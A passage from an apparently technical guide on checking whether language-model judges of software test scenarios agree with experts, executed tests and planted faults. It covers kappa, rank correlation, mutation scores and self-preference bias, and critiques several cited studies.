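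Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Some of that agreement would occur even if they guessed, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. To find chance agreement, the team multiplies the two raters' shares of YES, multiplies their shares of NO, and adds the results. Suppose two experts decide whether each of 50 sets would catch a wrong time limit. Both say YES to 20 sets and NO to another 20. They disagree on the other ten, each saying YES to five. They agree on 40 of the 50 sets, or 80%. Each expert says YES half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

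On the five-level specificity scale, ordinary kappa penalizes scores of 4 and 5 from two raters as heavily as scores of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when the scores are close. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can do the same and also handles more than two raters.

The ten disagreements can show where the rubric is unclear. One expert may have counted a link opened "the next day" as more than 24 hours old, while the other noticed that it could be 15 hours old. The rubric should specify which reading applies, and a judge that got that item "wrong" may only have used the other reading. After measuring their agreement, the experts discuss the items they disagreed on and settle on an answer. The team also keeps the original verdicts, because the settled answers make the task look clearer than it was.

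Disagreement between experts also limits how well any judge can score. If two experts' specificity scores correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the average of k such experts:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.6, the average of two experts' scores has a reliability of 1.2 ÷ 1.6 = 0.75, and the average of three has a reliability of 0.82. Even a judge whose scores matched every scenario's true quality would correlate with the two experts' average at only about the square root of 0.75, or 0.87. The formula can't detect a mistake that both experts share. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, covers fuller methods for deciding how many items and raters a study needs.

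### Yes/no verdicts

A judge can agree with experts on most scenarios and still miss most of the bad ones. Suppose the experts accept 90 of 100 scenarios and reject ten. If the judge passes all 90 good scenarios and eight of the ten bad ones, it agrees with the experts on 90 + 2 = 92 scenarios.

The experts passed 90% and the judge passed 98%, so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 88.4%. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.884) ÷ (1 − 0.884), or about 0.31. The two experts in the previous example agreed only 80% of the time, but their kappa was twice as high because their verdicts were evenly split between pass and fail.

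The table compares this judge (A) with a program that passes everything and with another judge (B) that has the same raw agreement.

| | Agreement | Kappa | Bad scenarios caught | Good scenarios rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90% | 0 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
| Judge A | 92% | 0.31 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
| Judge B | 92% | 0.62 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 90 |

A team that reports only agreement can't tell judge A from judge B. Kappa separates them, but the team needs the last two columns to make a decision, because they show what kind of mistake each judge makes. If people will read every rejected scenario anyway, B's six false alarms take a few minutes to check. Ten bad scenarios are too few to measure the catch rate precisely. A catch rate of 2 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%. With 30 bad scenarios, a measured rate of 80% would have a margin of error of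 about 14 points either way.

Judge A is invented, but lenient judges like it exist. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 models that judged whether pieces of feedback were valid. They recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but were much worse at catching invalid feedback. A model's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons, did not predict how well it did this.

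The opposite mistake, rejecting good scenarios, matters more when bad ones are rare. If one scenario in 1,000 were bad and judge B kept the same error rates, it would reject eight scenarios correctly and 666 wrongly out of 10,000, so only about 1% of its rejections would be right. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes this happening at MagicSchool, whose AI products for schools handle millions of messages a month. Only 0.6% of the judges' flags pointed to real failures. The team raised this to 49% by choosing a model for each judge separately, softening the rubrics, and requiring several runs to agree before flagging anything.

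All 21 of MagicSchool's judges still caught every case in a set of egregious failures written to test them. But requiring unanimous runs is most likely to miss subtle failures, and a set of egregious ones can't be used to measure how many. For test scenarios, the sample should include some like the 72-hour scenario, which looks sensible but misses the fault.

### Scores on a scale

Specificity scores call for other measures. Rank correlation shows whether the judge puts scenarios in the same order as the experts. Spearman's version, written ρ, replaces each score with its rank and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If there are no ties, the formula is:

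ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here are five scenarios with made-up scores, each averaged over two experts or several runs of the judge:

| Scenario | Experts | Judge | Expert rank | Judge rank | Judge's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Q | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2 | 3 | +0.5 |
| R | 3.5 | 4.8 | 3 | 2 | +1.3 |
| S | 2.5 | 4.2 | 4 | 4 | +1.7 |
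| T | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5 | 5 | +2.0 |

The judge's and experts' ranks differ by one for Q and R, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9. But the judge's mean absolute error is 1.2 points, while giving every scenario the experts' median of 3.5 would produce an error of only 0.8. The judge orders these scenarios well but can't usefully apply a pass mark of 4, because its scores would pass all five.

The contradiction arises because the judge's errors are all in the same direction, with scores 1.2 points too high on average. Subtracting 1.2 from each score leaves the ranking unchanged and cuts the error to 0.56, which is lower than the error from the constant guess. The team should calculate this correction on one half of the sample and test it on the other, because a correction always looks good on the scores used to calculate it.

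The judge's errors, meaning its scores minus the experts', can also show a bias towards length. If the error grows with length, the judge gives more credit for length than the experts do. Comparing length with the judge's scores alone wouldn't show this, because longer scenarios may be more specific and deserve higher scores.

The judge has to be compared with experts separately on coverage, fault detection and specificity. It may be accurate on the first and close to guessing on the second, and a pooled figure would hide the difference. Comparing only overall verdicts is a poor substitute. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a judge's overall verdict its rubric explains, and found judges whose verdicts departed from their own criteria. Such a judge could agree with experts overall for reasons unrelated to the rubric.

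### Three judges of Gherkin scenarios

Rathnayake and colleagues made the fullest comparison of model judges and human experts on Gherkin scenarios. They used 500 user stories, each with a written description of the requirements, from four products of IntelligenceBank, a marketing software company. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash each wrote one scenario per story, 1,500 in all. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and DeepSeek-R1 then judged the scenarios.

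Six quality-assurance professionals, each with more than ten years' experience, rated 600 of the scenarios from 1 to 5. These scenarios came from all three generators and covered 200 stories, 50 from each product. Two of the professionals rated each scenario independently, and a moderator chosen from the six settled their differences. The table shows Spearman's correlation between each judge's scores and the experts' final ratings.

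| Scenarios written by | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3 as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Gemini | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

DeepSeek came first in every row, although its lead of 0.01 on GPT-4o's scenarios is too small to be meaningful with 200 items. The judges also agreed with the experts more closely than automatic measures that compare each scenario with one written by the company's staff. Most of those measures correlated with the experts at 0.18 or less, and the best, BERTScore, at 0.40 to 0.48. The result supports using a judge to sort scenarios for human attention, as the paper recommends, but not letting it make the decision, because the judges' correlations with the experts still leave many scenarios in the wrong order.

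The study can't show how close the judges came to human performance. The paired experts gave different ratings to only 65 of the 600 scenarios, which is very few for a five-point scale, but they would often have agreed by chance if most scenarios got a 4. The paper reports no kappa, which would correct for chance agreement.

It is also unclear what the scores measure. The judges' prompt combined clear and testable steps, coverage of all the requirements, precise expected results and correct Gherkin syntax into a single score. A vague scenario that covers everything and a precise one that covers half could both get a 3. The experts used a simpler scale, on which 5 meant that the scenario perfectly met the requirements. Some of the disagreement between judges and experts may therefore come from their different criteria.

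The generators had a third set of instructions, which were to write one scenario for the most important "happy path", meaning the case in which everything goes right. A generator that followed them would leave out expired links and wrong accounts, and the judge would mark it down for incomplete coverage.

DeepSeek-R1's advantage may come from reasoning before it answers, whatever the prompt says. The prompt asked for the rating before the reasons, so GPT-4o and Claude 3 had to give a number first. The study didn't test this explanation.

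#### Who rated what

The correlations above compare scenarios by the same generator. Comparing the generators is harder because each had its own raters. Evaluators 1 and 2 read only Claude 3's scenarios, 3 and 4 only GPT-4o's, and 5 and 6 only Gemini's. The experts' average scores were 4.06 for Claude 3, 3.79 for GPT-4o and 3.39 for Gemini. Claude 3's higher average may reflect better scenarios or more lenient raters. If GPT-4o's raters were a quarter of a point stricter than Claude 3's, that would account for nearly all of the gap between the two generators.

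A different allocation would have avoided this without extra work. Each pair of raters could have taken a third of the stories and rated all three models' scenarios for them, which again comes to about 200 scenarios per person.

The confusion matters because DeepSeek disagreed with the experts about the order. It put Claude 3 first, as they did, but placed Gemini above GPT-4o. The other two judges matched the experts' order. So the judge with the highest correlation on every generator's scenarios was the only one to rank the generators differently, and the design can't tell us whether DeepSeek or the raters' strictness was responsible. (A later section uses the same averages to ask whether GPT-4o and Claude 3 favoured their own scenarios.)

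#### An impossible average

After the comparison with experts, Rathnayake and colleagues used DeepSeek in place of people to score scenarios for all 500 stories. Its scores for one set-up should roughly match the earlier scores, because the generators used the same inputs, plain prompt and temperature of 0 both times. The last column below shows the average score the other 300 stories would need to produce the overall average if the 200 were part of the 500.

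| Generator | Experts, 200 stories | DeepSeek, 200 stories | DeepSeek, 500 stories | Needed from the other 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 4.06 | 4.04 | 4.18 | 4.27 |
| GPT-4o | 3.79 | 3.55 | 4.63 | 5.35 |
| Gemini | 3.39 | 3.72 | 4.17 | 4.47 |

GPT-4o's average of 4.63 over 500 scenarios gives a total of 2,315 points. The first 200 scores add up to 710, so the remaining 300 would have to average 5.35 on a scale with a maximum of 5. Even if all 300 had been perfect, the overall average would have been only 4.42. An easier batch of scenarios therefore can't explain the rise.

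Ordinary variation between runs is too small to explain the unexplained rise of 1.08 points either. The paper also reports results for two values of top-p, a setting that restricts a model to its most likely tokens and should make no difference at a temperature of 0. GPT-4o's average still differed by 0.19 between the two values, so gaps of about that size elsewhere in the study may be noise.

DeepSeek may have become more lenient between the two experiments, but if so, mainly toward GPT-4o, since Claude 3's average rose by only 0.14. Or one of the two tables may contain an error. The paper doesn't discuss the difference.

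The paper's advice depends on which of the two figures is right. The paper recommends the plain prompt for GPT-4o because it scored 4.63, while a prompt with examples scored 3.90. If the plain prompt's real average were near 3.55, adding examples would help. Using the higher figure instead of the lower one also moves GPT-4o from last place to first among the generators. Rathnayake and colleagues have published their data and code, so another team could rescore the 200 stories to check which figure is right. Until someone does, the correlations with experts are the more reliable part of the study, though they use the same data as the lower average and would be less reliable if that table were wrong.

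### How far agreement carries over to other tasks

A judge that agrees with experts on one task may not do so on another. Norman and colleagues, whose work on position bias came up in the previous section, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges made by nine companies. They used three existing sets of human-labelled answers. MT-Bench records which of two chatbot answers people preferred, JudgeBench has answers that are objectively right or wrong, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. Here are the kappas of six of the judges:

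| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.435 | 0.653 | 0.873 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.396 | 0.325 | 0.622 |

On MT-Bench, all 21 judges scored between 0.376 and 0.511, so a buyer might reasonably have picked the cheapest. Scores on JudgeBench ranged from 0.271 to 0.875, and Llama 3.3 70B dropped from fifth place to 20th. The researchers switched off or minimised the models' reasoning to make the comparison fair, which may have widened the gaps on harder questions.

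Fault detection resembles the tasks in JudgeBench because it has a correct answer. A set of scenarios either would or wouldn't fail under a given fault, whereas specificity is closer to a matter of preference. Huang and colleagues recommended GPT-4o-mini for scoring coverage, but it was among the weaker judges on JudgeBench, so a team shouldn't assume it can also trace what a faulty system would do. None of the three benchmarks contains test scenarios graded on this rubric, so the team's own expert sample is better evidence than any of them.

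Norman and colleagues warn mainly about raw agreement, which on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which kappa corrects for, but the arithmetic doesn't support that. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people on 84.8% of pairs. With three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) and chance agreement of about a third, kappa would be (0.848 − 0.333) ÷ 0.667, or 0.77, but the paper reports 0.489.

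The two figures probably differ so much because they cover different items. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, and kappa apparently includes them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.489 implies about 66% agreement with ties included, which is close to what Soumik found for several judges on the same benchmark. Soumik's best set-up agreed with people 71.0% of the time and had a kappa of 0.549, a gap of 16 points. Kappa is still worth reporting, but much of the gap comes from leaving out the hard cases. The same thing would happen to a team that left every UNCLEAR verdict out of its agreement figure.

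The study also reports almost no link between an answer's length and the verdict, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This seems to conflict with the results of Soumik's padding test, which measures the effect of length more directly because it kept the content fixed.

Norman and colleagues end with a minimum checklist. A team should report kappa, show each pair in both orders, repeat the scoring at least three times with caching off, and use at least two benchmarks of different kinds. If a judge's verdicts are almost perfectly repeatable, the team should check for position bias before trusting them.

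### Google's advice on auditing judges

Google published a similar method in October 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

- Score the same output several times. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
- Compare the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, because a lenient judge looks accurate when most of the test items are valid.
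- Use several judges, with a separate one for each criterion and at least two different models on the same output.

The second part describes judge A exactly. The third needs more care because judges can share a mistake. Google suggests that agreement between models can help teams spot deteriorating scores without immediate human review, and Microsoft lists it as one of three marks of a reliable judge, along with self-consistency and agreement with people. A new disagreement is a good reason to call in a person, but continued agreement is only weak evidence that the verdicts are right.

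*Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, an undated guide for web developers from Google's Chrome for Developers, describes a procedure for comparing the judge with people. The team labels 30 to 50 examples as PASS or FAIL, with more failures than passes and a mix of obvious and subtle ones. The team then adjusts the prompt until the judge matches, for example, 85% of the labels.

The 85% target is for raw agreement, so how hard it is to reach depends on the mix of passes and failures. The guide suggests 10 passes and 20 failures. A program that always answered FAIL would match 67% of those, well below the target. On the 100 scenarios in the worked case, a program that always answered PASS would match 90% and meet the target. A team that adopts the 85% target should also use the guide's mix, or measure agreement with kappa instead.

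The guide also recommends bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing 30 items at random from the labelled set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the agreement for each draw. This shows how much the result depends on a few items, but not whether the team has fitted the prompt too closely to the labelled set, because every draw comes from that set. To check for that, the guide sets aside 20 labelled examples that nobody uses while adjusting the prompt.

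Twenty examples make a small final test. A judge whose true agreement with experts is 85% would agree with them on about 70% to 100% of the examples in most sets of 20, so a fall to 75% could easily be chance. With 100 held-back examples, the range narrows to about 78% to 92%. Teams that can't get 100 scored at once can add a few expert-scored scenarios each month, as long as they stop treating an example as unseen once someone has changed the rubric because of it.

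## Checking the scores against executed tests and planted faults

Agreement with experts can't confirm that a fault-detection score is correct, because the experts are also predicting. Except in simple cases like the 48-hour fault, whether a scenario would fail depends on code the expert may never have read. If two experts make the same wrong assumption about that code, they will agree with each other, and a judge whose scores reflect the same assumption will look accurate.

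Yang and colleagues measured how much it helps to see the fault. Two experienced competitive programmers wrote test inputs for 20 of the contest problems. When they had only the problem description, one input exposed 56.2% of the incorrect programs and 20 inputs exposed 97.2%. When they could read an incorrect program, one input written for it exposed the mistake 93.3% of the time. Part of the gap between 56.2% and 93.3% was unavoidable, because no single input can expose every mistake. Qwen3-32B, the best of the language models in the study (all now old), nearly matched the experts with 20 inputs, at 95.7%, but exposed only 43.8% of the mistakes in programs it could read. A judge of fault detection needs to be good at reading a program and finding its mistake, because it has to work out what a specific faulty system would do.

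### Counting the faults that tests catch

Running the tests replaces the prediction with a count. For the password-reset site, the procedure is:

1. Draw a sample of scenario sets, including some that the judge scored low.
2. Write the step definitions that make the scenarios run.
3. Run every test on the correct system, and set aside any that fail.
4. Plant one fault, run all the tests, note which fail, and restore the code.
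5. Repeat step 4 for each fault.
6. Compare the results with the judge's verdicts.

Step 3 matters because a test that fails on a correct system would seem to catch every fault. The team should still count the tests it sets aside, since they are defective too.

The programmer who writes the step definitions can distort the result in step 2. Scenario 3 specifies only "an error". If the programmer makes the code look for the message "This link has expired", the test becomes stricter than the scenario, and the scenario gets credit for precision it lacks. The code should check only what the scenario states. It also helps if the programmer hasn't seen the planted faults or the judge's verdicts.

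Some faults are more informative than others. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gives a simple measure:

difficulty of a fault = 1 − (tests that reveal it ÷ all tests)

Only scenario 2 reveals fault A, the link that still works after its first use, so the fault's difficulty is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. No scenario reveals fault D, the missing account check, so its difficulty is 1. If the site crashed on every reset link, scenarios 1 and 2 would fail but scenario 3 would pass, because a crash counts as an error, and the difficulty would be 0.33. Faults that every set catches, or that no set catches, can't separate good sets from bad ones. A few that no set catches are still worth keeping, because any YES from the judge on them is a mistake. The team should drop changes that don't alter what the system does, such as replacing 24 hours with 1,440 minutes, since no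 test could catch them.

Suppose the team runs 20 sets against ten faults, which gives 200 results to compare with the judge's answers. These numbers are invented:

| | Tests caught the fault | Tests missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Judge answered YES | 72 | 48 |
| Judge answered NO | 8 | 72 |

The tests caught 80 of the 200 faults (40%), but the judge credited them with 120 (60%). It gave credit for 90% of the real catches and 40% of the misses. Such a judge may still rank the sets correctly. To check, the team counts the YES answers and the caught faults for each set and calculates the rank correlation between the two counts.

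If the planted faults are the ones listed in the rubric, this comparison tests only whether the judge traces them correctly. It can't show whether the list represents the mistakes programmers will make. To check that, the team plants another ten faults not on the list and correlates the number caught with the same scores.

### TestGeneralizer, scored by mutants and by a judge

Few studies score the same tests both ways. Qi, Lin and colleagues (2026) did so in *Generalizing Test Cases for Comprehensive Test Scenario Coverage* for TestGeneralizer, a system that takes one Java method and one developer-written test for it, and writes more tests. A language model first answers multiple-choice questions about what the original test should expect, looking up other code in the project when an answer is uncertain. It then lists the details that could usefully vary, chooses values for them, and turns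 each combination into a test, repairing any that don't run.

The main comparison used seven open-source projects with 989 developer-written tests, each standing for a scenario that the generated tests ought to cover. For each method, both measures use the same average:

scenario coverage = total credit for the developers' tests ÷ number of developers' tests

They differ in how a developer's test D earns credit. The mutation-based measure compares it with a generated test G:

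credit = mutants that both D and G kill ÷ mutants that D kills

A program pairs each developer's test with at most one generated test, choosing the pairs that give the highest total. An unpaired test earns 0. In the other measure, a judge reads the tests and awards all or nothing:

credit = 1 if the generated tests fulfil D's scenario, otherwise 0

The judge also removes generated tests once it has matched them to a developer's test, so they can't count twice. The judge ran at temperature 0, and the results are averages of three runs.

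Suppose a method has two developer-written tests, and the generated tests paired with them kill 60% and 90% of the same mutants. Mutation-based coverage is the average, 75%. The judge's figure could be 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on whether it accepts neither, one or both of the matches.

Qi and colleagues ran TestGeneralizer with two different models. They gave the seven projects equal weight in their averages, but one project supplies 627 of the 989 scenarios, so the table also includes averages weighted by each project's number of scenarios.

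| Model inside TestGeneralizer | Mutants, equal weights | Judge, equal weights | Mutants, weighted | Judge, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 80.4% | 70.2% | 75.8% | 61.2% |
| o4-mini | 77.3% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 62.8% |

The DeepSeek version does better on the mutant measure and the o4-mini version does better on the judge's scores, whichever weights are used. A team choosing between the two models would therefore choose differently depending on the measure.

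Bias could produce this pattern, but how depends on which model did the judging. According to the paper, the model that generalised the tests also judged them. Read literally, this means DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini each judged their own version, though Qi and colleagues never name the judge for each column of results. If each did, the o4-mini version may be ahead only because o4-mini is more lenient or favours its own work more. If o4-mini judged both versions, self-preference could explain its version's lead. No outside judge scored both, so the study can't separate these possibilities.

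Qi and colleagues attribute the gap between the measures to partial credit, which would also be an innocent explanation. If DeepSeek's tests often kill most of the right mutants without completing the scenario, they will score well on the mutation-based measure and badly with the judge. The judge's score can also be the higher one. In ofdrw, a library for a Chinese document format, one developer's test checked three ways of clipping a drawing, and TestGeneralizer wrote a separate test for each. The judge accepted the three together as covering the scenario, while the mutation-based measure, which can match the developer's test to only one generated test, gave a credit of 0.33.

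The reversal is less impressive project by project, since it occurs in only two of the seven. In ofdrw, which has 28 scenarios, the DeepSeek version leads by 75.3% to 42.1% on mutants but trails by 47.6% to 64.9% with the judge. Without that project, the o4-mini version has the higher equally weighted average on both measures. The reversal remains in the weighted averages because of itext-java, which has 627 scenarios, but the judge's overall preference is only 1.6 points, or roughly 16 of 989 scenarios, which could easily be chance. The results are public, so someone could test the partial-credit explanation by counting a developer's test as covered only when the overlap reaches, say, 80%. If the order then matched the judge's, there would be little reason to attribute the reversal to bias.

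Another experiment in the paper casts more doubt on using a judge's score to measure fault detection. The researchers gave the o4-mini version worse starting tests. They first deleted every check from the developer's test, then cut it down to a bare call to the method. Average mutation-based coverage fell from 77.2% to 60.9%, while the judge's score fell from 73.4% to 63.7%. In ofdrw, mutation-based coverage fell from 42.1% to 9.1%, but the judge's score fell only from 64.9% to 60.1%. The judge may still have been right, because it was asked whether the tests fulfilled the scenarios, and tests can address most of the right situations while catching very few faults.

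Larger differences showed up on both measures. TestGeneralizer ranked first on both, followed by ChatTester, a rival system, then o4-mini on its own, and finally EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for tests without a language model. Neither measure counts useful tests that the developers hadn't thought of. To assess those, the researchers offered 27 to the maintainers of four projects, who had accepted 16 and were still considering the other 11. Fifteen of the 16 accepted tests went to a single project, so the acceptance rate is weak evidence about projects in general.

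### How well planted faults stand in for real ones

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants and gives a reason to use mutants in place of real bugs. It concludes that mutation testing on the changes that introduced real faults would have reported a surviving mutant, and that a developer who acted on it could have prevented the bug.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether mutation scores track the detection of real bugs when language models write the tests. Eleven models, two of them in two modes, wrote tests for 318 Java methods, each with a known bug. A bug counted as found if at least one test passed on the repaired method and failed on the buggy one. When the models had worked from the repaired code, the share of bugs a model found had a correlation of 0.863 with its average mutation score and 0.861 with its branch coverage. With only 13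 data points, the mutation score result is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.6 to 0.96, but planted faults seem useful for ranking generators.

Among test sets generated by the same model, the number of mutants a set killed correlated only weakly with whether it caught the bug in the method it tested. A judge validated against mutants may therefore be good at comparing generators but poor at identifying the weak test sets from one generator. A team that needs to identify those sets should calculate the correlation separately for each generator.

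The correlation of 0.863 is based on the share of all mutants that the tests killed. When the researchers counted only the mutants that the tests reached, the correlation fell to 0.493 and was no longer statistically significant. Faults in code that the tests never reach should therefore stay in the total as misses. Earlier studies of human-written tests attributed much of the apparent link to the number of tests, but that number made little difference here.

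All of this holds only when the generator is given correct code. One buggy method for comparing two pieces of text returned "false" when they had the same letters but different internal types. A model given that method wrote a test that expected "false". Similarly, a generator given reset code with a mistaken 48-hour limit might write a scenario in which a 30-hour-old link works. That test would fail on the correct system, so step 3 of the procedure would expose it.

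Undoing old bug fixes is another way to create faults. Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests*, undid real fixes in Django and pandas, two large projects written mainly by people, and in a tool written entirely by Claude. In each project, 95% to 98% of the tests added with a fix failed when the fix was removed, as they should. Tests for the same changes killed only 45% to 53% of the mutants in the changed code. A mutation score of 50% for one test therefore doesn't mean the test is bad.

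The overall percentage of mutants killed can also hide an important survivor. One test in the Claude-written tool killed 57% of the mutants in the code its commit had changed, and 55% in a wider set. The code handled lowercase and uppercase words separately, but the test checked only uppercase words. Almost all of the mutants were in the surrounding code, and the only one in the lowercase part survived. Someone who read the list of surviving mutants would have found that the test didn't cover lowercase words.

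Leith also had AI agents score nearly 1,000 tests on a rubric, so reading tests can be compared with running them. The agents marked 19 tests as having weak checks, and manual inspection confirmed a defect in every one. Running the tests with the fixes undone flagged 38, of which 16 were defective. Five tests were in both groups, so of the 30 defective tests that either method found, the rubric missed 11 and execution missed 14. Execution can miss a bad test when the fix added a new function, because any test that calls the function fails once it is removed, however weak the test's checks. A test that scores well on the rubric is still worth running, and one that catches few faults is worth reading.

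### Predicting the result instead of running the tests

Running every test against every fault is slow. One alternative is to train a model to predict the outcome. In *RM-RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to about 22,000 examples, each containing source code, existing tests and one new test, with labels from real runs. The models make three yes/no predictions: whether the new test runs successfully with the others, whether it raises line coverage, and whether it raises the mutation score.

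The best version, built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 0.69. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and 1 is perfect. The model's F1 was highest for line coverage, at 0.76, and lowest for the mutation score, at 0.63, up from 0.56 before training. Fault detection was therefore the hardest part to predict, even for a model trained on execution results and given the source code.

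The researchers then compared the share of useful tests from six generators according to real runs and according to the model. A useful test was one that ran and raised either coverage or the mutation score. Here are three of the six:

| Tests written by | Go, run / predicted | Java, run / predicted | All languages, run / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% / 41% | 7% / 27% | 36% / 33% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 56% / 40% | 2% / 18% | 30% / 29% |
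| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% / 41% | 1% / 14% | 8% / 27% |

Bruches and colleagues take the small overall differences as a sign that the predictions can replace full runs. For GPT-OSS 120B, the overall difference is one point, but only because the model was 16 points too low on Go and 16 too high on Java. Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors didn't cancel out, and it predicted more than three times as many useful tests as there were. Prediction took less than three hours, while building and running everything took days, so it is suitable for deciding which tests to run first. A judge that scores plain-language scenarios has even less information, since it can't see the code.

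### Checks that need no running system

Before the feature exists, a team can still test the judge by changing the scenarios in ways that have a known effect. Deleting the only scenario for an obligation must lower coverage, and making an expected result vague must lower specificity. Rewording a scenario without changing its meaning should leave every score unchanged.

The same method works for other judges. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, automated it for scorers of five qualities of text: faithfulness to a source, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. An AI agent reads the scorer's instructions, proposes changes that suit that quality, and states what should happen to the score. One change added a belittling remark without swear words to a neutral summary, and the rule was:

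score after the change ≥ score before − tolerance

The tolerance allows for random variation. The right rule depends on the quality being scored, since adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage.

A failed check counts against a scorer only if the check is sound. Ludwick and Hsiao required that the planned change suit the criterion, that the edited text actually contain the change, and that the expected effect apply to that particular text. Of 133 planned changes, 108 met the first condition, but only 71% of the texts written for those 108 made the change properly. The researchers sampled ten texts for each planned change and kept the 77 changes for which a majority of texts met all three conditions. Of these, 31 exposed at least one fault in a scorer, and all five scorers had faults.

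A single broken rule was enough to count a plan among the 31, and each scorer ran only once per text, so random variation may account for a few of them. GPT-5.2 classified the checks as sound or unsound, and no person confirmed the results. The faithfulness checks provide better evidence. The researchers tested 11 judge models on them, and ranking the models by the share of checks passed gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled summaries, with a rank correlation of 0.85. An earlier tool that used a fixed list of changes had a correlation of only 0.10. Nobody has shown a similar agreement with human labels for judges of test scenarios.

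For the reset set, the first check deletes scenario 2, in which Ana opens a used link. The second restores it and replaces its two-line ending with "Then the page shows an error". The rubric gives these correct scores:

| Version | Coverage | Fault detection | Specificity of scenarios 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3/5 | 2/4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Scenario 2 deleted | 2/5 | 1/4 | 5, none, 3 |
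| Scenario 2 has a vague ending | 3/5 | 2/4 | 5, 3, 3 |

Deleting scenario 1 would be a worse check. That scenario covers the obligation that a valid link lets the user set a new password, but in scenario 2's starting state, Ana has already done so. A judge could reasonably count the obligation as still covered, so the third condition might not hold.

If coverage stays at 3/5 after the deletion, the lines the judge quotes for obligation 2 will probably show why. It may have accepted scenario 3's error page as a test of used links. In the second check, the scores that should stay the same are as informative as the one that should fall. The vague version still catches fault A, because a system with that fault would offer Ana the password field instead of an error. If the judge lowers the fault detection score anyway, it is showing a halo effect. Changing 72 hours to 25 in scenario 3 is a similar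 check in the other direction, since it should raise only fault detection.

Where the exact scores can be worked out, as here, the code should check the judge's scores against them as well as checking the direction of the change. A judge that gives the original set 5/5 for coverage and the shortened set 4/5 has responded correctly to the deletion, but it has credited two obligations too many both times. At temperature 1, each version also needs several runs.

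Deletions deserve the most attention, because judges seem to overlook what is missing. Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, planted 547 defects in diagrams that describe the parts of a software system, then asked three models, each with two prompts, to list the problems. The judges detected 96% to 98% of the unrelated items added, but only 62% to 73% of the parts removed. If most of the planted defects had been conspicuous additions, the judges would have looked much better than they were.

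The same study shows why the checks should include unchanged and reworded scenarios. GPT-5 mini found 86.6% of the planted defects, almost as many as GPT-5.3 Codex at 87.1%. On diagrams with no planted defects, people accepted 35.5% of the problems that GPT-5 mini reported and 63.7% of those from GPT-5.3 Codex. These two figures are rough because the people often disagreed with one another at first. A judge that reports problems everywhere will find most planted defects by accident. Similarly, a judge that lowers a test scenario's score after any edit would pass every check based on a deletion or a vague ending, and only the reworded scenarios would reveal the fault.

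## Measuring whether a judge favours its own model family

A judge that gives its own model's scenarios the highest scores may be biased, or that model may write the best scenarios. You can't tell which from the scores alone. To measure favouritism, a team needs other evidence of how good the scenarios are, from other judges, people, or a program that has the right answers.

Rathnayake and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3 each judge their own test scenarios and each other's, and the published averages show the problem. The last row is GPT-4o's average minus Claude 3's.

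| Scenarios written by | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3 as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 4.47 | 3.79 | 4.04 | 4.06 |
| GPT-4o | 4.38 | 3.78 | 3.55 | 3.79 |
| Gemini | 4.19 | 3.48 | 3.72 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o minus Claude 3 | −0.09 | −0.01 | −0.49 | −0.27 |

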